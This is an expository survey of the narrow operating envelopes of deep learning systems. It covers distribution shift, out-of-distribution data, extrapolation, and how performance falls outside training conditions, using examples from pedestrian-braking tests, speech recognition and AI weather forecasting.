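# Narrow operating envelopes of deep learning systems and the problem of unknown performance-relevant variables

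## What an operating envelope is

The operating envelope of a machine is the set of conditions under which it works well enough for its purpose. The term comes from aviation, and engineers also apply it to deep learning systems, whose behaviour comes from a neural network fitted to examples. The operating conditions of such a system might include the lighting, the position of a camera, the hospital that produced a scan or the wording of a prompt. Deep learning systems often perform very well inside their envelope and much worse just outside it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an American expert committee, describes a racing drone whose learned controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second. Human champions easily beat the same drone on a slightly different track. The committee also describes medical models that lose accuracy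 on scans from another hospital or another manufacturer's machine.

### Training and the held-out test

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions or billions of them. To make one that detects pedestrians, engineers gather images and have people mark where the pedestrians are. A training program repeatedly runs the network on these images, computes a loss (a number that measures the network's errors), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. No one writes down what a pedestrian looks like. The trained network follows some rule that gave few errors on those images, and engineers usually cannot determine the rule by inspecting the parameters.

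A low loss on the training images might only mean that the network has memorised them. Engineers therefore run a held-out test, in which they score the network on images kept out of training. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) describes the usual routine, in which a team collects one pool of data and divides it, so the training and test examples come from the same source. The statistical argument for the test assumes that every example is an independent random draw from a single probability distribution, the training distribution. This assumption is abbreviated as i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". If it holds, the held-out error rate is a good estimate of the error rate on future draws, and the uncertainty is easy to calculate. For a network that gets 5 percent of 10,000 held-out images wrong, the standard error is about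 0.2 percentage points, so the long-run error rate is almost certainly between 4 and 6 percent.

That calculation applies to future images only if they also come from the training distribution. If the pool contained almost no foggy images, the network could fail on all of them with little effect on the score. Kuwajima and colleagues note that developers either don't know how their data relate to the data in operation or implicitly assume that the two are alike. The National Academies committee adds that formal bounds on a network's loss exist but rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice, and that nobody can trust a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data. Coverage is hard to define because every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel. Many projects also reuse data collected for another purpose, so the range of conditions is whatever those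 data happened to include.

A single score also averages over conditions that may differ a great deal. In *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019) imagine a car's perception network that is tested in Palo Alto and then used in Seattle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network succeeds 98 percent of the time on dry days and 70 percent in rain. If 95 percent of the test days are dry, it scores 96.6 percent. If only 60 percent of the days in use are dry, it succeeds 86.8 percent of the time, though the network has not changed. O'Brien and colleagues use essentially this reweighting, multiplying the success rate in each region of the test space by the probability of that region in the new setting and adding up the results. Their method requires at least one test from every region, and it can account for rain only if someone has thought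 to include it as a condition.

### From aircraft to networks

An aircraft's flight envelope is, at its simplest, a region on a chart of speed against altitude. Below a certain speed the wings stall, and above another the airflow starts to buffet the aircraft. These two limits get closer together at high altitude, where the air is thin. A chip's data sheet similarly gives a temperature range because heat changes how transistors behave. In both cases, engineers know from physics which variables to measure. Lift, for example, depends on airspeed, air density, wing area and the wing's angle to the flow, so engineers don't need to test whether paint colour affects it.

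The idea of an operating envelope applies fairly directly to learned components with a few physical inputs. The weight estimator in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) has the helicopter's flight envelope as its domain, which the designers describe with 14 flight parameters. They have no obvious formula linking the inputs to the weight, so they cannot state the right output for a given input and must instead set a statistical requirement, such as an average error below a threshold. For a system that works from camera images, nobody has a similar list of parameters to start from, and even the colour of the paint might affect performance.

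The definition has the same form either way. Let f be the system, c a setting of every condition on some list, and P(f, c) the expected performance of f under c, for example its success rate. For a threshold t, the operating envelope is

E(f, t) = { c : P(f, c) ≥ t }.

Before calling an envelope narrow, one has to settle what goes on the list, where the threshold lies and what the system is for. Real measurements show how much hangs on this. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 sport utility vehicles at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road at night. Each car had a camera-based system that is supposed to detect a pedestrian and brake. The researchers varied the street lighting and the mannequin's clothes, and recorded how much of its speed the car shed before impact. With low beams on, the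 Mazda gave these averages, each from at most six runs:

| Mannequin's clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| White | about 34% | about 34% | about 34% |
| Black with reflective strips at the joints | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a threshold of 30 percent, the envelope includes every cell except those with reflective strips. At 80 percent, it includes only one cell. The envelope depends just as much on which variables are listed. If an engineer lists lighting but forgets clothing, P(f, c) at 20 lux is an average over what the pedestrians wear: 84 percent if they all wear black, about 45 percent if the four outfits are equally common, and zero if they all wear reflective strips. O'Brien and colleagues call a domain "fully observed" when it includes every variable that affects the outcome.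 They achieved this in a simulated robot task with three variables, and they treat images and speech as only partially observed.

How high the threshold should be depends on the use. The racing drone was good enough for winning on the original track. The National Academies committee notes that a 5 percent error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while safety standards require failure rates below one in a billion for some critical subsystems. At that level, the envelope of an image classifier may well be empty. The threshold can also vary between conditions. In an example specification by Kuwajima and colleagues, a driving system must recognise 90 percent of pedestrians and 80 percent of vehicles by day but 85 percent of each at night, because the mix of road users and the priorities change.

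Some researchers include more than accuracy in P. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, define a "competence envelope" as the region of conditions in which a system's predictions and explanations both meet stated guarantees. They chart it along four axes of stress: data drift, data scarcity, tampering and shortage of computing resources. These are summary measures, so a drift index can rise when it starts to rain or when a technician swaps the camera, and the index alone does not show which happened. Shakhovska and colleagues also stress that a system gives no warning when it leaves its envelope. Unlike an aircraft, which usually shakes when close to a stall, a network far outside its envelope keeps returning answers in the usual format, often with high confidence.

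### Declared, tested and actual envelopes

The conditions for which the maker says a pedestrian detector is fit may differ from those in which it has been tested and those in which it actually works. The first set is the declared envelope, which the car industry calls the operational design domain. For example, a maker might declare a detector fit for paved roads, by day and by night, at up to 60 km/h.

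The tested envelope is the set of conditions in which someone has tried the system. In the United States, the eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets a minimum tested envelope for most cars built from September 2029. The tests take place at 0 to 40 °C on a dry road free of large cracks, with clean sensors and no rain, fog or smoke, and the car does not drive towards a low sun. The pedestrians are mannequins built to a federal specification, and the child mannequin appears only in daylight. Daylight means at least 2,000 lux at the road surface and darkness at most 0.2 lux, not counting the car's own lights. The required tests cover no light levels in between, which leaves out a properly lit crossing at night, since the Federal Highway Administration, as Kidd and Spivey note, recommends lighting crosswalks to 20 lux. Makers may test at these levels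 too, but the standard does not require it.

The actual envelope is the set of conditions in which the detector reaches the threshold. Nobody ever sees all of it. Kidd and Spivey sampled a small part in 167 runs with three cars. The Honda hit the mannequin in 84 percent of its runs, the Mazda in 88 percent and the Subaru in 2 percent. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for the mannequin in reflective strips, and the Honda did not slow for the reflective jacket either. People wear such strips because lights at the wrists, knees and ankles help human drivers recognise a moving body. Kidd and Spivey do not know why the strips had the opposite effect on two of the cars, but they suggest that the systems may have detected the strips as a broken-up shape rather than a whole human form.

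The sample was small, but a second set of tests supports the same conclusion. *AAA*, a news item in AASHTO Journal, reports that in tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, high-visibility clothing at night had effects ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. AAA also found that night-time avoidance in its tests rose from zero in 2019 to 60 percent in 2025. An actual envelope therefore applies to one version of one system, and a measurement of it goes out of date.

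### Performance-relevant variables

A variable is performance-relevant for a system if changing it within a stated range, with everything else held fixed, changes expected performance by more than a stated amount. In symbols, v is relevant to f over a range R and a margin δ if there are two values a and b in R, and some setting r of the other conditions, for which

| P(f, v = a, r) − P(f, v = b, r) | > δ.

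Without the range and the margin, the definition would include almost every variable, since almost any change to an image will shift a network's output slightly. Holding the other variables fixed distinguishes a variable that affects performance from one that is only correlated with poor performance. For example, if a detector does badly near roadworks, the cause could be the workers' clothing, the barriers or the dust, and crash records alone may not show which.

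The phrase "some setting" matters because a variable may affect performance only at certain values of the other variables. When the mannequin wore black or white, the Honda did not slow in the dark but did slow with street lighting. When the mannequin wore the reflective jacket, the Honda did not slow at any light level. An experimenter who had tested only the jacket would have concluded that lighting was irrelevant. Relevance also differs between systems. Clothing determined whether the Mazda braked, while the Subaru stopped before reaching the mannequin in all but one run, regardless of clothing.

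In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) gave an early warning about brittleness, the inability of an algorithm to adapt to conditions "outside a narrow set of assumptions". For example, a speech system may understand a New Yorker but not someone from Appalachia saying the same sentence, and a car's vision system may lose the lane when snow covers part of a lane marking. Engineers usually respond by collecting more examples of the condition that caused the failure. Cummings doubted that this could keep pace, since each new sensor needs its own data for each new set of conditions. She also warned against treating demonstrations as tests. On NASA's scale of technological maturity, a prototype that works in a "relevant" environment is one level below a system that works in a realistic one, and she placed the driverless cars of the time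 at the lower level.

Most people would think to list snow and accents as conditions, so these examples raise the question of why a trained network's actual envelope is so often narrow. One possible reason, which Kidd and Spivey offer, is that testing organisations all use mannequins that meet the same requirements, which may encourage makers to design for the mannequin. The reflective strips raise a different question, which is why the boundary of an envelope may lie along a variable that nobody listed. The researchers found the strips' effect because they had decided to vary the clothing.

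Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, reserve the term "novelty" for data that lie inside the declared domain on every listed parameter but would fall outside it if the list included one more. A mistake about the range of a listed parameter is a different problem. In their example, a learned component for take-off is specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed on take-off, so the component may meet Mach 0.5 in service. An airspeed reading exposes that mistake, but engineers have no reading to check for a parameter that was never listed.

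## What counts as outside the training distribution

A model can sometimes make correct predictions on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data from a distribution other than the training distribution. Calling the reflective strips OOD is therefore not enough to explain why the cars failed to brake for them. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, states that "a model cannot make correct predictions outside its training set". Taken literally, this is false, because every held-out test image is outside the training set and models classify many of them correctly. It is also false as a claim about distributions, but explaining why requires distinguishing the ways in which new data can differ from old.

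### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input, such as an image, and y the correct answer for it. Write P for probability in training and Q for probability in use. (P is not the performance measure of the previous section here.) The training distribution covers pairs of inputs and answers, and it factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

A distribution shift is any difference between P(x, y) and Q(x, y). *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) sorts shifts by which factor of the joint distribution changes. The numbers in the following examples are invented.

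In covariate shift, the frequency of the inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same: P(x) ≠ Q(x) and P(y | x) = Q(y | x). The move from Palo Alto to Seattle in the previous section is an example. Rainy days become more common, and the network's success rate falls from 96.6 to 86.8 percent, although it does no worse in rain than before.

In label shift, the frequency of the labels changes, P(y) ≠ Q(y), but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, P(x | y) = Q(x | y). Suppose half the patients in the training data have a disease, and a shadow appears on 90 percent of the scans of sick patients and 10 percent of the scans of healthy ones. A patient with a shadow is then sick with probability 0.9. In a screening clinic where 5 percent of patients are sick, that probability falls to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 0.32. A network that reports disease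 whenever it finds a shadow still misclassifies 10 percent of patients, but about two-thirds of the patients it reports as sick are now healthy.

In concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same but the correct answers change (P(x) = Q(x) and P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x)). Suppose a company used to label a person walking a bicycle as a cyclist and now labels such a person as a pedestrian. If 4 percent of images show such a person, a network that followed the old rules perfectly now has a 4 percent error rate, even though the distribution of images hasn't changed.

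Researchers have not used these terms consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that P(y | x) stays fixed under some definitions of covariate shift but changes under another. Their own definitions also depend on the direction of causation. Covariate shift can occur only where the input determines the answer, as in detecting card fraud, and label shift only where the answer produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. P(x) and P(y | x) can also change together, a problem they considered impossible to solve at the time. An engineer cannot always identify the kind of shift from new inputs alone because, as Tasche (2023) points out, different joint distributions can have the same distribution of inputs.

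### Rare inputs and impossible inputs

A covariate shift may make familiar inputs more common, or it may introduce inputs that could never have appeared in training. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs with non-zero probability. Suppose fog appears in 0.1 percent of training images and 20 percent of images in use. Engineers can correct for this by giving each foggy training image a weight of 0.20 / 0.001 = 200. In a pool of 10,000 images, ten foggy ones would then carry a fifth of the total weight, so the corrected score would be right on average but very noisy. If fog were outside the training support, calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes both limits and adds that in many modern high-dimensional problems, the training data do not cover the new setting.

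Looking through the pool does not settle which case applies. If one image in 10,000 shows fog, a random pool of 10,000 images contains no fog about 37 percent of the time.

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) treat rare and unseen inputs together. They construct a shared distribution with density proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the input densities in training and in use, so that it concentrates on inputs common in both. They then move from the training distribution to the new one in three steps and record how much the loss rises at each. The first step, from the training inputs to the shared ones, measures the effect of difficult but familiar inputs becoming more common. The second keeps the shared inputs but switches from the training labels to the new ones, which isolates the change in P(y | x). The third,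 from the shared inputs to the new ones, measures the effect of inputs that were rare or absent in training.

Their main example is a model that predicts employment from census data. They trained it on data from West Virginia, where it is 70 percent accurate, but it is only 61 percent accurate in Maryland. The remedy depends on which step accounts for most of the drop in accuracy. It might be to reweight the West Virginia data, to record additional variables, or to survey the kinds of people who barely appear in the West Virginia data. The method needs some labelled data from Maryland.

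A single strange input doesn't show that the distribution has shifted. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes out-of-distribution data from outliers, which may come from a sparse region of the training distribution. One foggy image, for example, could be a rare draw from the training distribution or an ordinary draw from a new one.

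### Four hard cases

If a car maker's training images contain no fog, foggy images lie outside the support of the training distribution. Most people would call this a covariate shift, since a pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian. Strictly speaking, covariate shift requires P(y | x) to stay the same, and nobody can check this because P(y | x) is undefined for inputs that never occur in training. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for OOD detection methods, takes "distribution" in image classification to mean the distribution of labels. Under that definition, fog alone does not make an image OOD, because the image must show a kind of object that the training labels leave out.

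Now suppose the training images include fog and include trucks, but never a truck in fog. An engineer who checks one variable at a time finds nothing new, although the combination is outside the joint support. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, study this situation, known as compositional shift, and work out which unseen combinations a classifier can reach from the ones it has seen. Write each combination as four digits for fog, clear air, truck and car. A foggy truck is then a foggy car, minus a clear car, plus a clear truck:

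(1, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1, 0).

Mahajan and colleagues assume that each attribute contributes a separate term to the log-probability of an image. They prove that, if so, a classifier with the same additive form can handle every combination of attributes that can be written as a weighted sum of the training combinations, with weights adding up to one, and that no method can guarantee more. If the training images showed only foggy cars and clear trucks, no method could be guaranteed to handle foggy trucks. Real fog may well violate the assumption, for example by hiding a pale trailer more thoroughly than a dark car.

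An ordinary network has no such guarantee. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) reports an experiment with simple shapes in which a model fitted the training combinations almost perfectly but failed on the full set. *AnyGoal* (2026) makes a similar point about world models, which are networks that predict the results of a robot's actions. Two world models may make the same predictions everywhere in the training data but different ones for new combinations of familiar objects and actions.

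The person walking a bicycle is a pure case of concept shift. The images are still in-distribution under any definition that considers only P(x), so no measure of how unusual an image looks could detect the error.

A robot with worn motors is harder to classify. At first its camera delivers familiar images and its network sends the commands that used to be right, but the arm no longer moves as far. The formulas for classifiers have no term for the arm. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, provide one for systems that learn by acting and receiving rewards. They factor a single step as

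P(s, o, a, s′, r) = P(s) P(o | s) P(a | s, o) P(s′ | s, a) P(r | s, a, s′),

where s is the state of the world, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. A shift can enter through any of the five factors. If a is the command that the network sends, worn motors change P(s′ | s, a), the transition dynamics. One could also describe the case as concept shift by letting y be the best command for a given image. On either description the images can stay as they were, at least until the faulty movements bring unfamiliar scenes into view. Such latent faults return in the section on experiments.

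Wibowo and colleagues also give an example in which two changes cancel out in the observations. A robot starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera correctly shows "left". Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The robot still observes "left" 70 percent of the time, but all of those observations are now wrong. None of the studies they selected for comparison had tested a change in how the state of the world turns into an observation.

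| Case | P(x) changes | Outside the training support | New kind of label | Right answer for a given x changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog absent from training | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fog and trucks, never together | Yes | Yes, though neither is new alone | No | No |
| Person with bicycle, new marking rules | No | No | No | Yes |
| Worn motors | Not at first | Not at first | No | Only if the answer is a motor command |

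With large language models, it is often unclear which distribution is the training distribution. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, note that developers train these models in stages, first on a large body of text, then on example instructions and responses, and then on data such as people's preferences. They define an input as OOD with respect to a stage if it is improbable under that stage's data. A programming request in an odd format might be ordinary for the first stage but OOD for the second. The model may then have the knowledge it needs but still not follow the instruction.

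Outsiders often can't compare an input with the training data, because many developers do not disclose it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain no typing errors, and the paper tests the model on text with errors added. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, counts even the scoring rule as part of the distribution. It also warns that a language model may look robust only because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

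### A bound on the error in a new setting

A theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, limits how much a shift can hurt. It concerns a yes-or-no classifier h from a set H, for example all the classifiers that one network could become with different parameters. Let s stand for the source, meaning the training distribution, and t for the target, meaning the new setting. For every h in H,

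εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(s, t) + λ.

The left side is the target error, which the engineer wants to know. The first term on the right is the source error, which a held-out test estimates.

The divergence d(s, t) compares source and target inputs by how often pairs of classifiers in H disagree on them. It is twice the largest gap between any pair's disagreement rates on the two sets of inputs. If one pair disagrees on 1 percent of source images and 21 percent of target images, d is at least 0.4 and adds at least 0.2 to the bound. Estimating d requires no labels, because it only compares classifiers with each other. In practice, engineers can train another classifier to tell source images from target images, and the better it does, the larger their estimate of d. Differences between the settings that don't affect the output of any classifier in H don't increase d.

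The last term, λ, is the combined error on source and target of the best single classifier for both, which Ben-David and colleagues call h\*. The proof starts with the target, where the error of h is at most the error of h\* plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree. That rate is at most ½ d higher than their rate of disagreement on the source, which is at most εₛ(h) + εₛ(h\*). Adding these gives the bound, with λ = εₛ(h\*) + εₜ(h\*).

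λ cannot be estimated without target labels, because εₜ(h\*) is the rate of disagreement with the correct answers in the new setting. In the bicycle example, d is zero because the images have not changed, and εₛ(h) is zero because the network was perfect under the old rules. But every classifier must get the bicycle images wrong under either the old rules or the new ones, so λ is 0.04 and the bound equals the true error of 4 percent. If the company had kept its rules, the unlabelled images would be the same, but λ would be zero.

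*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes λ as "inestimable" without target labels, and reports an analysis showing how to estimate it when some are available. Changing how the network represents its inputs does not solve this problem. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) constructs an example in which, after such a change, the source error and the divergence are both small but the target error is large.

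The full theorem also includes a term for estimating d from finite samples, which grows with the flexibility of H, as measured by its VC dimension. With a VC dimension of one million and 100,000 unlabelled images from each setting, this term is about 60, so the bound is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Even when the bound is informative, it is only an upper limit, so a network's error may be low despite a large divergence.

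### Extrapolation in high dimensions

Another definition is geometric: an input is outside the training data if it lies outside the convex hull of the training points. An image, for example, is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with non-negative weights that add up to one. In one dimension it is the range from the smallest value to the largest, and in two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) follow the usual convention that a system interpolates inside the hull and extrapolates outside it. They dispute the common belief that networks work well because they interpolate.

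"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls outside the convex hull of the training points approaches 1, unless the number of training points exceeds about 2^(d/2) / d. That threshold is about 51 points at d = 20 and about 11 trillion at d = 100. The ImageNet images used in the paper have 150,528 dimensions.

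The hull is not much more useful in a network's features, the numbers it computes from an image before giving its answer. Balestriero and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and chose some of its 512 features at random. With 10 features, 90 percent of the ImageNet test images were inside the hull of the training images, but this fell to 26 percent with 20 features and 1 percent with 30. The test images were ordinary held-out images, with no deliberate shift. Almost every success and failure on a held-out test of this kind is therefore an extrapolation in the geometric sense, so being outside the hull doesn't predict whether the network will succeed or fail.

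An input inside the convex hull of the training data can also be unfamiliar. If the training set includes a photograph of a truck and one of an empty road, the average of the two lies in the hull, but it looks like a double exposure, unlike anything the camera normally records.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that generalising in high dimensions requires extrapolation even without a distribution shift, and attributed this to the high intrinsic dimension of the data. Balestriero and colleagues found that extrapolation is needed even for data lying along a single curve, if the curve winds through many dimensions. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that image classifiers extrapolate, even with only 64 features, but describes the extent as "significant yet limited". This shifts the question from whether an input is outside the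 convex hull to how far outside it is and what the network does there.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue that an input's distance from the training data does not by itself determine whether a network will get it wrong. Many networks compute functions made of straight pieces, and they extend the last piece indefinitely beyond the training data. Suppose such a network has learned x² for inputs between −1 and 4, and its last piece leaves the point (4, 16) with a slope of 8. At x = 10 it returns 64 instead of 100. If the true function were a straight line, the network could be right at any distance.

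In one test by Rocha and colleagues, a model that had recovered the exact rule behind the data could determine the answers to 56.3 percent of the distant queries. Distance-based measures marked those queries as the most uncertain. Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that produced the data. This standard is demanding because it concerns exactness rather than accuracy, whereas an engineer who needs 90 percent of pedestrians detected can often accept an approximation.

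### Distance, density and performance

Distance is more informative when it is measured in features that matter for the task, but the network may not have learned those features. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector based on distance between features scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, even though dogs were a new class.

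Materials science provides the best evidence that density in the right representation helps. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) tested models on more than 700 tasks in which the training data excluded a group of materials, such as every compound containing a particular element. Most of the tasks were easy. In one database, a graph neural network predicted the energy of formation with an R² above 0.95 (1 is perfect) for 85 percent of the excluded elements. The researchers therefore call a test set "statistically" out-of-distribution (OOD) if the distribution of some attribute differs from that in the training data, and "representationally" OOD if the examples also lie outside the region that the training data cover in the model's representation.

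To find that region, they reduced the representation to a two-dimensional map and estimated the density of training examples around each test example. When they left oxygen compounds out of the training data, 87 percent of those compounds fell in sparse areas, where R² was close to zero. For some of the remaining oxygen compounds, R² was above 0.9. When they left out magnesium compounds, 76 percent fell in well-covered areas. Average error tended to fall as density rose, but density did not perfectly predict the errors on individual materials.

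Distance between features can mislead about both how unfamiliar images are and how well a network will classify them. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), a study of radar images, a test based on this distance flagged 66 to 94 percent of one image set as outliers, depending on the network and the settings, but the networks classified that set very well on average. In *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026), a study of skin lesions, images from a different collection were typically closer to the training data than the ordinary held-out images were, in all 13 versions of the network. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) lists another approach, which predicts performance from how often separately trained models agree. Like distance, agreement is measured without labels, so it cannot detect a change in the labelling rules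 that leaves the images the same.

The radar images were OOD by the study's own test but inside the operating envelope for any reasonable threshold. The rainy days in Palo Alto were in-distribution, but the success rate on them was 70 percent, so they would be outside the envelope of a network that has to succeed 95 percent of the time. Calling data OOD compares them with a particular distribution in a particular representation. That comparison doesn't include how well the system performs or how well its users need it to perform, and the operating envelope depends on both.

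*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, blurs this difference. For models whose training data are secret, it uses a drop in performance as the evidence that its images are OOD. If a drop in performance were what made data OOD, models would do worse on OOD data by definition, and no experiment could measure how much a given departure from the training conditions reduces performance.

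## How performance falls as conditions depart from training

Critics often call deep learning systems brittle. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) pointed out that the word implies both that a system works very well within certain bounds and that it breaks easily outside them. He doubted both, arguing that the most celebrated networks were far too unreliable for safety-critical work even within their bounds, and that their performance outside them declined gradually instead of collapsing.

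### Reliability inside the bounds

Safety standards for aircraft, cars and other machinery sort functions into levels according to how often they may fail. In Lohn's summary, the lowest aviation level allows about one failure per thousand hours and the highest about one per billion hours. Suppose a network classifies ten images a second and every error counts as a failure. In a thousand hours it classifies

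10 × 3,600 × 1,000 = 36,000,000

images and may get only one of them wrong. That requires an accuracy of 1 − 1/36,000,000, or about 0.99999997. The lowest automotive level is a thousand times stricter. When Lohn wrote, the best networks gave the right label to somewhat less than 90 percent of ImageNet images, so at ten images a second they would have made more than one error every second.

Even if a network met the target, engineers would struggle to prove it. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in 36 million, they would have to test the network on about 108 million independent images and find no errors. ImageNet's standard validation set, by comparison, has 50,000 images.

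The calculation is strict because it counts every misread image as a failure of the whole system. A car records many images of the same pedestrian and can still brake after misreading one. Lohn notes that the standards apply to whole functions, so engineers may build a reliable function from less reliable parts if the parts fail independently. Two independent detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 would both miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million cases. But two networks trained on the same images may well fail in the same conditions. If heavy rain impairs both, they will miss the same pedestrian in rain much more often than that.

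Lohn's first doubt therefore holds at the thresholds used in safety engineering, but the best image classifiers of 2020 would have met a threshold of 80 percent.

### Degraded images and accented speech

To test the second claim, Lohn took 1,000 random ImageNet images and altered them in ten ways, each at ten strengths. He used three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, one large patch that hid part of the image, and many small patches that hid about the same total area. He then ran five standard networks from 2014 to 2016 on the altered images without retraining them.

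Accuracy mostly declined gradually, although some alterations caused a fairly sudden drop. Under Gaussian blur it fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off well above chance. The decline also varied by network. Two VGG networks lost comparatively little accuracy when images became brighter or darker, while Inception did badly on those images but was among the steadier networks under noise. All five networks lost more accuracy to many small patches than to one large patch of equal area. Snow resembles the small patches, so an engineer who tested only a single obstruction, such as a leaf on the lens, would underestimate the effect of snow.

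Some of the smoothness comes from averaging. A network either labels an image correctly or it doesn't, so the change for any one image is abrupt. If the 1,000 images fail at different points, the average curve slopes gently. The choice of scale also affects the curve's shape. Lohn lengthened the sides of the large patch in equal steps, so at half strength it covered only a quarter of its final area, and he warns that this makes the decline look slow at first and faster later.

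He concluded that the networks' decline was "not so starkly different from humans", but he did not show the altered images to people, and the earlier comparison he cites, by Geirhos and colleagues, found that people did better than networks on most kinds of alteration.

For speech, Lohn used published word error rates for Deep Speech 2, a 2015 speech-to-text system, and for people who transcribed the same recordings.

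| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Read news, 1992 test | 3.10% | 5.03% |
| Read news, 1993 test | 4.42% | 8.08% |
| Read books, clean | 5.15% | 5.83% |
| Read books, harder | 12.73% | 12.69% |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.94% | 4.85% |
| Commonwealth accents | 14.85% | 8.15% |
| European accents | 18.44% | 12.76% |
| Indian accents | 22.89% | 22.15% |
| Real background noise | 21.59% | 11.84% |
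| Simulated background noise | 42.55% | 31.33% |

The system made fewer errors than the human transcribers on three of the four sets of read speech, but more on every accented or noisy set. Lohn described its decline as gradual and comparable in size to theirs. But between the 1992 news test and real noise, the system's error rate rose sevenfold, while the human rate rose by a factor of 2.4. If the limit is a 15 percent error rate, the system's envelope includes read speech and two groups of accents, while the human envelope also includes European accents and real noise. A system that declines gradually can therefore still have a narrow envelope if its error rate passes the limit partway through the decline. It is also unclear how much these recordings differed from the training data, which Lohn notes may have included similar accents and the same kind of noise.

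These systems are all about ten years old. Weather forecasting provides newer evidence on how networks perform in unfamiliar conditions. It also allows unusually good experiments, because researchers know which weather is in the training data and can retrain a network without some of it.

### Training without the strongest cyclones

An AI weather model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead. It can forecast many days ahead by using each prediction as the next input. Physics-based models instead solve equations for the movement and heating of air.

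In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI weather model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They used the FourCastNet model and a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, range from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger ones have lower pressure at the centre.

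The researchers removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly those with a cyclone of Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data. As a control, they made a training set of the same size by removing samples at random while keeping all the strong cyclones. They also made one set without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic and one without them in the western Pacific. They trained five networks on each of these four sets and five on the full data. They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, repeating each forecast from 51 slightly different starting states.

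The networks trained on the full data or on the control set forecast these storms fairly well, though they tended to make them too weak. The networks trained without strong cyclones failed. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all the forecasts from the full-data and control networks went below 970 hPa, the study's limit for Category 5. All 255 forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. When a forecast began after a storm had passed the 988 hPa limit, these networks predicted that it would weaken towards the pressures in their training data. A forecaster relying on them would have prepared for a Category 3 storm and would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

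Since the control networks did well when trained on equally little data, the missing storms must have caused the failure. The failure did not show up in the usual scores, because the networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms.

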